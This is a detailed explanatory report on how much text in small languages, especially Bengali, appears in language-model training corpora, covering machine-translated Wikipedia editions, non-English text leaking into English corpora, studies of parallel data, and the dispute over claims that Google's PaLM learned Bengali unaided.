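Wikipedia makes up a large part of the text in many small languages, and its edit histories give more direct evidence of how an article was created. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), a comparison of Wikipedia's language editions, checked 889 articles. It flagged an article if an editor had created it with Wikipedia's own translation tool, if the account that created it had a name ending in "bot", or if such accounts made up more than half of its recent editors. The flagged share was 41.5% in Swahili (44 of 106 articles), 15% in Hindi, 13% in Vietnamese, and at or below 7% in most European editions.

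These shares could be too high if editors rewrote drafts from the translation tool until none of the machine's wording was left, or too low because text pasted in from Google Translate leaves no tag. The articles covered a set list of concepts, so they aren't a random sample of Swahili Wikipedia.

Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedia editions told MIT Technology Review that they estimated between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine reviewed the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained some machine-translated text. Both figures are informed guesses rather than measurements.

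Greenlandic Wikipedia is the best-documented case. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them had contributed to the edition in two decades. According to the magazine's article *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), Kenneth Wehr, a German student of the language, began managing the edition in about 2021 and started by deleting almost everything. People who did not speak Greenlandic had filled much of it using translation programs. Eurac Research's *Greenland* describes many pages that looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders and contained meaningless words and absurd claims. New machine-made articles kept appearing after the deletions. A later proposal was to close the edition and move what was left to Wikimedia's Incubator, where volunteers try out new editions.

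People can do similar damage without translation software. In August 2020 it emerged that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written about a third of Scots Wikipedia, mostly in English with altered spelling. Editors reviewed the edition and deleted most of those articles. The edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021, and had 34,000 in November 2026.

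Deleting an article doesn't remove it from crawls that Common Crawl has already published, and corpora such as FineWeb2 combine crawls from many years. Language identifiers are unlikely to reject these pages either, because even a meaningless translation can contain many character sequences typical of Greenlandic or Scots. Some identifiers are also trained on Wikipedia, so a bad edition can make them accept more text like it.

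### What such pages add to a count

Machine-made pages inflate estimates of how much text a language's speakers have written. Sangraha separately lists the 46% of its Bengali text that was machine-translated for the corpus. FineWeb2's published total of 6.15 billion Bengali words does not separate machine-made text from human writing. If a tenth of those words came from translation programs or language models, the total would include 615 million words that no Bengali speaker had written. The true share could be much higher or lower, and none of these studies reports it.

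Whether machine translation matters depends on what the count is for. If a model was trained on a million machine-translated Bengali pages, those pages disprove a claim that it had no Bengali training data as well as novels would. They are a poorer guide than novels to how well the model will write Bengali. If the pattern that Thompson and colleagues found also holds for Bengali, many of the pages will be short, generic advice written for English readers, with translation errors added.

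### Translations on separate pages

A translated page also corresponds to an original, unlike a page written independently. Such pairs are common. *CCAligned* (2019) reports finding 392 million pairs of apparent translations at separate web addresses in a search of 169 billion web documents. In 100 million of those pairs, one page is in English. The number of good translations must be lower, because Kreutzer and colleagues later found many faulty sentence pairs in the collection.

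A page and its translation usually end up far apart in training, but they could still help the model connect the two languages. Both contain the same names and numbers and present the same points in the same order, so a model that represents their content in similar ways can use what it learned from one to predict the other.

The closest thing to a test comes from Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on English web documents and machine translations of the same documents into French or Swahili. One version of the corpus kept each document and its translation as separate items in random order, while the other joined them into a single item. Everything else was the same.

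The models trained on separate documents did learn to translate. For English and French, the score rose from 2 BLEU early in training to 22 after 200 billion tokens, compared with about 10 for the model trained on joined documents. For English and Swahili, the model trained on joined documents scored higher at 120 billion tokens, with 12 against 9. These comparisons are weak evidence for either method because the scores for joined documents were erratic, and the English–French model's score fell to 0.24 at one point. Joining the documents first and separating them for the last 20 billion tokens gave better translations in both language pairs than using separate documents throughout.

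Huang and colleagues also tested the connection between the languages more directly, by giving each model a Swahili passage and the beginning of its English original, then adding the rest of the original. In the model trained on separate documents, this raised the probability of the matching Swahili tokens by about 45% on average, after allowing for the effect of adding unrelated English. In models trained on joined documents, the increase was between 86% and 99%. A model can therefore learn to use an English text to predict its Swahili translation without having seen the two together, though it learns this better if it has.

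But both versions of the corpus contained the translations. Without a third version, in which the Swahili documents had no English counterparts, there is no way to tell how much the pairing contributed. The model might have connected the languages just as well from unrelated text.

*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) also compares joined translations with separate ones, so it can't show what happens when a model sees no translations. Leino and Tiedemann trained four English–Finnish models on 200 billion tokens each, with joined sentence pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. By the end of training, the similarity between representations of English and Finnish sentences with the same meaning was about the same in all four models, and the joined pairs had at most made it develop faster early on. However,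 to keep the subject matter constant, the researchers took 5% of every model's text from the collections of translated sentences, so the 0% model probably saw both halves of many pairs separately. They note that their ordinary web text may contain translations as well.

Some evidence suggests that models don't need corresponding pages. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) trained separate models for different languages on texts that were not translations of each other. A single rotation was enough to map one model's internal representations onto another's, and the match improved with more data, larger models and more closely related languages. However, the team needed translated sentences to find the rotation. A model trained on two languages at once has to learn the match during training, without being given a rotation, and corresponding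 pages might make that easier.

Shao and colleagues found that removing bilingual documents from a corpus made translation much worse, which suggests that any translations left on separate pages were a weak substitute. But their corpus was ordinary web text, where most pages have no translation, whereas every document in the corpus Huang and colleagues used had one.

A direct test would be to train two models on the same English pages and the same amount of machine-translated Swahili. One model's Swahili would be translated from those English pages, and the other's from similar English pages that were not in the corpus. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, so it remains unknown how much a translation on a separate page helps a model beyond giving it more text in the language.

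## Other languages found in corpora meant to exclude them

Builders of English corpora filter out other languages and describe what remains as English, so they don't publish counts for languages such as Bengali. Since 2019, researchers have searched several of these corpora, along with one limited to a fixed list of languages, and found text in dozens of languages that the builders had tried to exclude or had never meant to collect.

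### French in GPT-2's training data

GPT-2 was an early case. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the model could do rudimentary machine translation "without task-specific training". OpenAI had trained it on WebText, 40 gigabytes of text from web pages, after removing non-English pages.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports about 10 megabytes of French in WebText, GPT-2's training corpus. The team ran a language detector on the corpus because GPT-2's translation scores, though low, surprised them. They had given the model several pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", followed by a new sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU into French and 11.5 into English, while the best system of the time that had learned without translated sentences scored 33.5 into English.

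The French text makes up 0.025% of the corpus, or perhaps 1.7 million words. That is almost exactly the share that Google later reported for Bengali in PaLM. Some of the French came with a translation, because English writers often quote a French remark and then explain it. The higher score for translation into English makes sense, since the model only had to process French and could generate text in English, the language it was mostly trained on.

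### Six English corpora, line by line

Blevins and Zettlemoyer made a much broader search in 2022, covering six corpora used to train well-known English models. BERT's training data was English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books. RoBERTa's training data added Stories, OpenWebText (a public reconstruction of WebText) and CC-News. T5's training data was C4, a filtered selection of Common Crawl pages.

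Blevins and Zettlemoyer labelled each line with a fastText language identifier and counted it as non-English if another language scored above 0.6. For C4, they labelled only the first 50 million documents, about 14% of the corpus, and scaled the total up to the full corpus. They then read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus.

| Corpus | Non-English tokens | Share of corpus | Bengali tokens | Flagged lines that were English or not language (of 200) |
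|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 983,000 | 0.05% | 2,500 | 25 |
| BookCorpus | 322,000 | 0.04% | 24,800 | 28 |
| Stories | 682,000 | 0.01% | 51 | 77 |
| OpenWebText | 18.6 million | 0.3% | 6,200 | 18 |
| CC-News | 201 million | 1.5% | 10,100 | 6 |
| C4 | 406 million | 0.22% | 48,600 in the 14% searched | 4 |

The C4 share is the published figure, but calculating it from the underlying token counts gives a share closer to 0.3%. RoBERTa's five corpora together were 0.78% non-English.

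C4 includes only pages that a classifier rated at least 99% likely to be English, yet it still contains hundreds of millions of non-English tokens. A page with a few lines in another language can pass such a filter. Dodge and colleagues, who released a public copy of C4 in 2021 and documented its contents, found that its largest source was Google's patent site, which includes patents machine-translated into English. A search for other languages would miss these translations.

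The most common leaked language in CC-News was Albanian, with 42.5 million tokens. It was ahead of Spanish and German, although both are more common on the web. The searched part of C4 had only 14,400 tokens of Albanian but 4.1 million of Korean, more than it had of Italian. A few Albanian news sites probably got into CC-News almost whole. The amount of a small language in an "English" corpus may therefore depend on a handful of sites, which would make that amount hard to estimate from another corpus.

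Bengali shows the same unevenness. More than half of the Bengali in RoBERTa's data, 24,800 tokens, came from BookCorpus, in which the identifier found no Hindi, Tamil or Urdu. Those tokens could be a single short book, or text that the identifier got wrong. Tokens in this study are roughly whole words, since English Wikipedia has about six bytes per token. RoBERTa's data therefore had about 43,600 words of Bengali. C4 had perhaps 350,000, which is fewer than three words in a million and about a hundredth of the share reported for PaLM.

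An English corpus can contain parallel text as well as text in other languages. Of the 1,200 lines read by hand, 921 were entirely in another language and 66 mixed English with another language. Another 19 contained a translation between English and another language, such as a Japanese word followed by its pronunciation and "college".

Most of the errors were in the corpora with the least foreign text. In Stories, 55 of the 200 flagged lines were plain English and another 22 contained no language. Dialogue in dialect was often flagged by mistake, as in "Dere's buzzards circlin' ova dem trees" from BookCorpus. Only 2% of the flags in C4 and 3% in CC-News were wrong, so their foreign-text totals are unlikely to be much too high.

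The counts of non-English text could easily be too low. Nobody read the lines that the identifier had labelled as English, and a Bengali phrase inside a mostly English line would not have counted, nor would a Bengali line that scored 0.5.

### Leaked text and what the models could do

Blevins and Zettlemoyer also tested whether models did better in languages with more text in the training data. One test measured how well a model predicted hidden words in 41 languages. The other measured how well it identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in about 50. For the second test, they froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations, using labelled sentences in each language. High scores therefore show that the representations distinguish parts of speech, a much more limited ability than writing or translating the language.

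The table gives rank correlations across languages. A positive number means that languages with more text, or with grammar closer to English, did better.

| Model | Hidden words: amount of text | Hidden words: similarity to English | Parts of speech: amount of text | Parts of speech: similarity to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
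| RoBERTa large | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| T5 base | – | – | 0.13 | 0.27 |

For RoBERTa, the amount of leaked text predicted performance much better than similarity to English did. The correlation was still 0.51 when the researchers trained the whole base model on the labelled sentences instead of freezing it. For BERT and T5, the correlation was weak.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer attribute this to the tokenizers. RoBERTa's can break any text into bytes, but the other two replace unfamiliar characters with a single "unknown" symbol. In Hindi, 43% of T5's tokens were that symbol. T5's training corpus, C4, probably had more Hindi than RoBERTa's, about 2.3 million words against 1.6 million, but T5 correctly identified only 38% of Hindi parts of speech, while RoBERTa large identified 81%. So a model can learn little of a language even when its corpus contains a lot of text in it. When the researchers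 left out languages that don't use Latin script, T5's correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.31.

Leaked text may well account for part of RoBERTa's ability in other languages, but the correlation can't establish this. The languages that leaked most, such as Spanish, German and Portuguese, also share an alphabet and many words with English. The study measured only syntactic similarity, so it would have missed the shared vocabulary. Those languages also tend to have plenty of labelled sentences for training the classifier.

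RoBERTa's training data had about 100 times as much Turkish as BERT's (682,600 words against 6,900). RoBERTa base was much better than BERT base at predicting hidden Turkish words, but it identified 68% of Turkish parts of speech correctly, compared with 78% for BERT base. More leaked text therefore doesn't reliably improve performance on every test, though the extra Turkish may still have helped, since the two models differ in other ways.

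RoBERTa also performed poorly on languages with little leaked text. Bengali was not tested, but RoBERTa's training data had similar amounts of Latvian (44,300 words) and Persian (37,200). RoBERTa large scored 75% on Latvian parts of speech and 67% on Persian, while giving each word its most common label scores 79% and 92%. In German, which had 37.8 million words, the model beat that simple method by 93% to 82%. This suggests that tens of thousands of words did little for a model of RoBERTa's size, though a larger model might learn more from them.

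### Why a clean comparison is difficult

Retraining a model on purely English text would test whether stray text in other languages causes its ability in those languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer doubted that anyone could do this at scale, because language identifiers make mistakes and people can't read billions of lines. Shao and colleagues ran a narrower test by retraining models after removing bilingual documents.

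*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to clean FineWeb and FineWeb2 more thoroughly. The procedure scored each sentence for code-switching, roughly the percentage of words outside the sentence's main language, and removed sentences that scored above 5. It removed about 48 million sentences in Indonesian alone. A sentence of 20 words or more could still keep one foreign word. The procedure also counted any word with a language score below 0.6 as belonging to the corpus's main language, so many short or ambiguous foreign words would have stayed.

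Zhou and colleagues found a match between models trained separately on different languages, which would be less surprising if the "Hindi" model had learned from a lot of English. They therefore ran GlotLID on 5,000 lines from each training corpus. In the nine main languages, English made up at most 0.1% of lines, or about 1 megabyte in a 1,000-megabyte corpus. They argue that this is too little to explain the match, since even the smallest corpora in the study had 5 megabytes in the model's own language.

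The argument is fairly strong for those nine languages, although checking whole lines misses English words within a line. Swahili is less clear because 1.5% of its lines were English. But the result is about how similar two models are when each has learned one language from plenty of text. A model trained only on English would still need some source for the meanings of Hindi words.

### Thai in BLOOM's corpus

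BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, was trained on ROOTS, a corpus of 46 chosen languages, including Bengali, and 13 programming languages. ROOTS was not supposed to contain Thai, Turkish, Greek or Russian. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022) trained BLOOM further on tasks in the same 46 languages. The resulting model, BLOOMZ, did better than chance in languages it had "never intentionally seen".

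Sutawika and colleagues took a random 1% of the documents in BLOOM's training corpus, about 51 million, used CLD3 to label the language of every sentence, and compared each label with the language the corpus builders had assigned to the document. Thai made up 0.006% of sentences, Greek, Turkish and Russian about 0.03% each, German 0.21% and Japanese 0.54%. Because BLOOM had trained on about 350 billion tokens, they estimated that it had trained on "a mere 20 million tokens" of Thai. The same calculation for Burmese, at 0.00003%, gives about 100,000 tokens.

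Many of the sentences labelled Haitian Creole or Estonian were probably short or garbled text that CLD3 misidentified. The check found four times as much Haitian Creole (0.12%) as Russian and twice as much Estonian, although Russian is far more common online than either. False positives are less likely for Thai, Greek and Burmese, which each have their own script. The figure of 20 million Thai tokens may even be too low, because it assumes that a Thai sentence takes as many tokens as an average one, and a tokenizer built for other languages probably splits Thai into more pieces.

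About half of the Russian sentences found in the check were in documents labeled as English, 19% were in source code, and 11% were in documents labeled as French. Of the Japanese sentences, 47% were in English documents and 8% were in code. Sutawika and colleagues suggest code comments and language mixing as likely sources.

BLOOMZ's results in these languages varied a lot from test to test. The task in XNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XCOPA and XStoryCloze, the task is to choose the more sensible of two continuations, and in XWinograd it is to identify what a pronoun refers to. For the figures below, all the prompts were in English and only the test items were in the other language.

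| Test | Chance | BLOOMZ, intended languages | BLOOMZ, unintended languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 33% | 53.0% | 45.7% |
| XCOPA | 50% | 72.5% | 54.3% |
| XStoryCloze | 50% | 81.7% | 61.6% |
| XWinograd | 50% | 60.1% | 56.0% |

In languages with barely any text in its pretraining data, BLOOMZ kept more than half of its advantage over chance on XNLI but lost most of it on XCOPA. The XCOPA questions were not impossible, because mT0, a smaller model whose pretraining had included those languages, got 72.7% right. The XNLI result alone gives a much more favourable picture of what BLOOMZ could do in them.

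Sutawika and colleagues raised the possibility that a model could beat chance on XNLI with little or no understanding of the language. It might, for example, just compare letters, since a sentence that follows from another often repeats much of its wording. To test this, they counted how many single-character changes it took to turn one sentence into the other. In Thai, the average was 79.1 for pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, 81.5 for contradictions and 82.6 for neutral pairs. Turkish and Greek had the same order and similarly small gaps.

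They concluded that these differences were probably too small to explain the scores. That rules out one shortcut fairly well, but others remain. Names and numbers are often the same in both sentences, and a model could learn a few common words, such as "not", from very little text. BLOOM could have learned far more from 20 million tokens of Thai. The result can't show whether the scores came from a small amount of Thai in the training data, transfer from other languages, or shortcuts in the test.

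Translating the prompts as well reduced BLOOMZ's XNLI score in the unintended languages to 36.5%, close to chance. Its score in the intended languages fell just as sharply, to 37.6%, so the low score does not prove that the model understood almost nothing in the unintended ones. BLOOMZ had learned its tasks from English prompts and did badly on this test without them in both groups of languages.

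### Newer and larger English corpora

*The Pile* (2021), an 800-gigabyte collection, was 97.4% English according to fastText. Its builders had not filtered other languages out of the data they collected themselves, and they had deliberately included proceedings of the European Parliament, so not all of the remaining 2.6% is there by accident. Some of it is probably code or mathematics that fastText mislabelled.

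Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens, was meant to be English only. Its filter kept every web page with an English score of at least 0.5 (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024, *Dolma*). The filter removed 61.7% of the data by size but, like C4's, scored only whole pages.

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found some of this text without a language identifier. They took 1,197 simple facts, such as the capital of France, and translated questions about them into 12 languages. For each fact and language, they counted the Dolma documents that contained both names, such as "France" and "Paris". A document with the Chinese names for both is almost certainly at least partly in Chinese. For some facts, the Russian names appeared together in more than 1,000 documents.

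OLMo, a model trained on Dolma, answered the Russian questions about those facts almost perfectly. Across all 12 languages, the chance of a correct answer rose with the logarithm of the number of documents, with a correlation of 0.93. Including English probably raises that figure, because English had both the most documents and the best answers. Within a single language, frequency predicted answers about individual facts less well. In Korean, a cutoff of 402 documents best separated right from wrong answers, but OLMo still got 238 facts below it right, a fifth of all the questions.

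Liu and colleagues attribute most of these cases to cross-lingual transfer from English. As evidence, they found that OLMo's representations of a question and its English version were more similar when it answered the question correctly than when it didn't. But many of the facts concerned continents or religions, which have few possible answers, so a model will sometimes guess correctly. Leaked text and transfer both seem to have contributed, and the researchers didn't change the corpus to measure how much each did.

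Bengali was not one of the 12 languages, but its share of C4 gives a rough estimate for Dolma. Just under three words in a million in C4 are Bengali. At that rate, Dolma's web pages, which have about 1.9 trillion words, would include about 5 million words of Bengali. The true figure could be several times higher, since Dolma's language filter was much more lenient than C4's, and a few unusual sites could raise or lower it. Even 50 million words would be less than 1% of the Bengali in FineWeb2. Leakage on this scale would hardly affect an estimate of how much Bengali text exists, but it would mean that a model trained on Dolma had been trained on some Bengali.

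Leaked text can also include translations. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes a model trained on nine languages from filtered versions of FineWeb and FineWeb2. The researchers added no parallel text, but the corpora already contained some.

### Models whose corpora nobody else can search

Developers of commercial and partly open models sometimes publish language shares instead of the corpus. *MEXA* (2024) cites English shares of more than 92% for GPT-3's training text and 89.7% for Llama 2's. Meta's table for Llama 2 lists only languages with more than 0.005% of the data, and Bengali is not among them. Llama 2 trained on two trillion tokens, so a language could have had almost 100 million tokens without being listed. The table also has a large "unknown" category, part of which is code.

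Asking a model which languages it knows cannot replace searching its corpus. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked five models to list the languages they supported, using 20 wordings of the request. Llama 4 Maverick listed between one and 183 languages, depending on the wording. The researchers then had each model write a sentence in every language it had listed and checked the sentences with GlotLID. For Llama 4 Maverick, 134 languages passed at least once, but English was the only one it both listed and wrote correctly every time.

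## The case of Bengali in Google's PaLM

PaLM's training corpus is private too, but Briakou and colleagues had access to it. In May 2023 they published counts of its Bengali text and of the Bengali sentences paired with English translations. The dispute over PaLM's Bengali had begun a month earlier, and much of the confusion was about who had claimed what.

### What Google and CBS claimed

PaLM's ability to answer questions in Bengali first drew attention at Google's developer conference in 2022. Pichai (2022) showed a prompt with two example questions in Bengali, each answered in both Bengali and English. PaLM then answered new questions in Bengali. It correctly named "Amar Sonar Bangla" as the national song of Bangladesh, which Pichai called unsurprising because one would expect that information to exist in Bengali. It also listed popular pizza toppings in New York, a subject on which Pichai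 expected less Bengali text.

Pichai then claimed that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English" and that nobody had "explicitly taught" it to answer questions or translate. He did not claim that PaLM had trained on no Bengali, and the remark about the national song suggests that it had trained on some. The demonstration was also not zero-shot, because the prompt included examples. Each example gave its answer in two languages, so the prompt itself contained a little parallel text.

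Earlier in the speech, Pichai had described a separate project, in which Google Translate was adding 24 languages using a method that learns to translate a language "without ever seeing a direct translation of it". Listeners could easily have thought this description also applied to PaLM. Google's blog post *Understanding the world through language* covers both projects and describes PaLM as able to answer questions "in new languages with very little additional training data". "New" could mean new to the model or only new to question answering.

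CBS made the stronger claim in a *60 Minutes* report on Google's AI research, broadcast on 16 April 2023. In the transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (CBS News, 2023), the narrator says that a Google AI program "adapted, on its own" after a prompt in "the language of Bangladesh, which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that after "very few amounts of prompting in Bengali" the program could "translate all of Bengali". Pichai next called such systems a "black box" that people in the field don't fully understand. The programme was edited, and the transcript doesn't show which question he was answering.

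Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, which labels every speaker, attributes the words "not trained to know" to the narrator. Neither Google executive said them on air. Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* later quoted the narrator's sentence as Pichai's and attributed the skill to Bard, Google's chatbot, but a CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM. Dhaka's Daily Star said that Bard had learned Bengali from a single English sentence, but reported in the same article that experts had rejected the claim. Asia News Network republished the article as *Google's AI apparently learned Bangla without any training* (2023).

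The clip spread again in early 2026. NDTV's *Amid Claims Around Sentient AI, Sundar Pichai's Comment On Models "Unexpected Capabilities" Viral Again* reports that Pichai described a model that translated Bengali without specific training for it, but in the broadcast, that description came from Manyika and the narrator.

### The objections and Google's reply

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, objected that Google's paper on PaLM listed Bengali in the training data. Mitchell argued that a Bengali prompt will easily bring out what a model has learned from Bengali training data. BuzzFeed News quotes Mitchell as saying that an AI can't speak "well-formed languages that you've never had access to". The Daily Beast quotes M. Alex O. Vasilescu, a researcher at MIT, as saying that a model could respond in Bengali only if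 its training data contained Bengali or an overlapping language, such as Assamese, Oriya or Hindi.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what Manyika's phrase "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone could have tested it, as AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) also reported. In a passage quoted by Bjarnason (2023), in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, Bender also argued that companies that "create ignorance about the training data" will naturally make a system's performance look surprising.

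Google spokesperson Jason Post told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed PaLM wasn't trained on Bengali. He said Google had trained the model on "basic sentence completion" in many languages, including Bengali, but had not trained it to translate, to answer questions in a question-and-answer format, or to translate information across languages while answering. "It learned these emergent capabilities on its own," Post said.

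The reply relies on a distinction between text and tasks that is less clear than it sounds. "Sentence completion" is ordinary pretraining. If a web page gives a Bengali sentence followed by its English translation, the model learns to predict the translation one token at a time, with the Bengali as context. This trains it to translate, even if nobody chose the page for that purpose. Whether Google's answer holds therefore depends partly on how many such pages PaLM's corpus contained.

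### How much Bengali 0.026% is

PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens. BuzzFeed News reported Bengali's share as 0.026%, so the number of Bengali tokens would be

780,000,000,000 × 0.00026 = 202,800,000

or about 200 million. The Daily Beast gives 194 million, from the datasheet in Google's paper. The small difference may come from source code. Without it, 741 billion tokens remain, and 194 million is 0.026% of that.

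The number of Bengali words in PaLM's training data depends on how many tokens its tokenizer uses per word. At two tokens per word, roughly the rate of a tokenizer built with plenty of Indian-language text, the training data would contain about 100 million words. At eight, close to Llama 3's rate, it would contain about 25 million. This range is equivalent to 250 to 1,000 novels of 100,000 words each.

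This is a very small share of the corpus. *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (2024) reports that PaLM's training data covered 124 languages and was about 22% non-English. If the other 123 languages had shared that 22% equally, each would have had 0.18%, about seven times Bengali's share. PaLM also had at most 2% as much Bengali as FineWeb2 later collected. But even the lower estimate is more than 500 times the 43,600 Bengali words that leaked into RoBERTa's training data.

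The percentage has the same weaknesses as other published shares. The Daily Beast describes the 194 million tokens as "in the Bengali alphabet", which suggests that the count excludes romanised Bengali, so the true amount could be higher. It could also be somewhat lower if the count includes mislabelled text, but no plausible error would bring it close to zero.

### How the researchers searched for translations

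A language's share of tokens doesn't show whether Pichai's claim about parallel sentences is true. Evidence on that comes from Briakou and colleagues, who searched PaLM's training data for text that combined English with any of 44 other languages. They chose languages that their identification tools supported and that had a standard translation test.

PaLM trained on blocks of 2,048 tokens, which Google made by joining short documents and cutting up long ones. The researchers split these blocks wherever one document ended and another began, and called each piece an instance. An instance is therefore either a whole document or a fragment of one. If a sentence and its translation fell in different blocks, the search did not count them as a pair, because the model never processed the two together.

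CMX, a language identifier for mixed text, then labelled the text word by word. It can assign at most two languages to an instance. The researchers counted an instance as bilingual if it had at least five words in a row in one of the 44 languages and at least ten in a row in English. They set a higher minimum for English because CMX labels too many words as English. They also excluded instances in which CMX left more than 10% of the words unlabelled.

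These rules miss many short mixtures. A Bengali post that quotes an eight-word English headline does not count as bilingual, and neither does an English article with a four-word Bengali proverb. An instance in Bengali and Hindi does not count either, because one of the two languages had to be English.

Within each bilingual instance, the researchers then matched sentences by meaning, using lists of numbers from a model called LaBSE. The search took each sentence in the language with fewer sentences and found the closest one in the other language. It measured closeness by the cosine distance between the two sentences' lists, u and v:

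distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The researchers kept pairs with a distance below 0.6. If a museum's page had twelve Bengali sentences and three English ones, they would look for a Bengali match for each English sentence and find at most three pairs.

Several filters removed pairs that were unlikely to be translations. Both sentences had to be between 3 and 200 tokens long, and neither could be more than twice as long as the other. They also had to differ by more than a few characters, so that a copied name or title would not count as its own translation. A second language identifier had to label the two sentences as different languages. The length rule may have removed some good Bengali pairs, since tokenizers often split Bengali into more pieces than English.

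### What the search found

About 1.4% of the instances were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translation. Briakou and colleagues report more than 30 million translation pairs in total, although their counts for the individual languages add up to about 28 million. French, German, Spanish and Italian accounted for 72% of the pairs. The search found pairs in all 44 languages, with the fewest in Gujarati (5,333).

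The researchers read 100 English–French instances by hand and found that the first step had made five errors, mostly because one of the two languages was not English or French. Another 55 instances had no translation. Twenty contained translations, such as the abstract of a mathematics paper in both languages. The last 20 had related content that was not a direct translation. In one, a forum user asked how to apologise in French for being disorganised, and another user suggested a sentence but warned that it sounded rather negative. A model could learn some French from such a discussion, but the search for translation pairs would probably find none in it.

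The table shows the counts for Bengali and five other languages. The last column gives the number of pairs for every thousand instances that were only in that language.

| Language | Instances in that language only | Bilingual instances | Instances with a translation | Translation pairs | Pairs per 1,000 single-language instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 109,994,921 | 6,743,637 | 1,929,032 | 6,618,381 | 60 |
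| Serbian | 8,092,018 | 70,905 | 17,333 | 49,316 | 6 |
| Pashto | 2,481,255 | 32,304 | 6,208 | 12,841 | 5 |
| Hindi | 1,356,198 | 250,512 | 42,737 | 121,092 | 89 |
| Bengali | 826,933 | 64,012 | 16,138 | 43,046 | 52 |
| Lao | 130,284 | 10,478 | 5,806 | 25,202 | 193 |

PaLM's data had 826,933 instances only in Bengali and 64,012 that mixed Bengali with English. About a quarter of the mixed instances contained translations, with an average of 2.7 translation pairs each. Bengali ranked 28th of the 44 languages by number of single-language instances, just behind Kyrgyz, which has far fewer speakers.

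Languages with more text also had more translations. Across the 44 languages, the number of single-language instances had a linear correlation of 0.944 with the number of bilingual instances and 0.938 with the number of instances with a translation. A web corpus with plenty of text in a language therefore probably contains translations to or from that language too. The number of translations is harder to predict for a small language. Pashto had three times as many single-language instances as Bengali but less than a third as many translation pairs, and Lao had almost 40 times as many pairs as Pashto for the same amount of text. Pashto's total is suspiciously high, at almost twice Hindi's, so it may include mislabelled text.

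Most of the translations came from web pages, Wikipedia and social media conversations. But measured in tokens, a quarter of the text in instances with translations came from books, most of them written in English. Such books can therefore be a considerable source of other languages, though the published figures don't show how much of the Bengali came from them.

### How reliable the counts are

Briakou and colleagues present their totals as lower bounds because the search did not cover source code or translations on separate pages. The published tables also have no separate count for romanised Bengali.

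A search can also count pairs that aren't real translations, though the evidence for this is mostly about French. To check the quality of the pairs, the researchers trained a conventional French-to-English translation system on 3.3 million of them. It scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection, so most of the French pairs they used must have been reasonably good translations. But the main table has 6.6 million French pairs, twice as many. For the translation system, the researchers required one sentence to be in English and the other in French, whereas for the table the two only had to be in different languages. The stricter rule probably explains much of the gap, in which case many of the pairs listed under French are not English–French.

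Nobody reports a similar check, or any manual review, of the Bengali pairs. Errors of this kind may be less common in Bengali because few languages share its script. If half of the Bengali pairs were wrong, about 21,500 correct pairs would remain.

The size of the corpus is also uncertain. The paper reports that 780 billion tokens were processed, but the token counts in its appendix add up to about 1.8 trillion, even without source code, and it does not explain the difference. The search may have covered more text than PaLM trained on, in which case the model would have trained on only some of the 43,046 pairs. Reducing the count in proportion gives about 19,000, and halving that for possible errors leaves more than 9,000. The table also has at least one clear mistake. It lists over two trillion English instances, more than the number of tokens, presumably because of three extra zeros.

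These problems make 43,046 a rough figure that could be several times too high or too low. It is still implausible that PaLM trained on no Bengali–English translations.

### What a few words of prompting changed

Manyika's remark that PaLM needed very little prompting is easier to check. Briakou and colleagues tested the full model on 1,012 sentences from English Wikipedia that translators had put into all 44 languages. The usual prompt gives the name of the source language and a colon, then the sentence, then the name of the target language and a colon. The researchers compared these language names with other labels they had found in front of translations in PaLM's training data.

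| Prompt | Examples | English to Bengali (chrF) | Output that was in Bengali | Bengali to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language names in English | 0 | 27.8 | 66.5% | 30.8 |
| The word "translation" in the target language | 0 | 40.6 | 90.4% | 30.6 |
| Each language's own name | 0 | 43.5 | 99.5% | 28.6 |
| Language names in English | 5 | 47.2 | 100% | 35.4 |
| Each language's own name | 5 | 47.1 | 100% | 35.3 |

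With the usual prompt, PaLM scored 27.8 for translation into Bengali. Writing the language's name in Bengali raised the score to 43.5, and five examples raised it to 47.2. Two-letter language codes, which sometimes appeared with translations into French or German but not Bengali, lowered the score to below 1.

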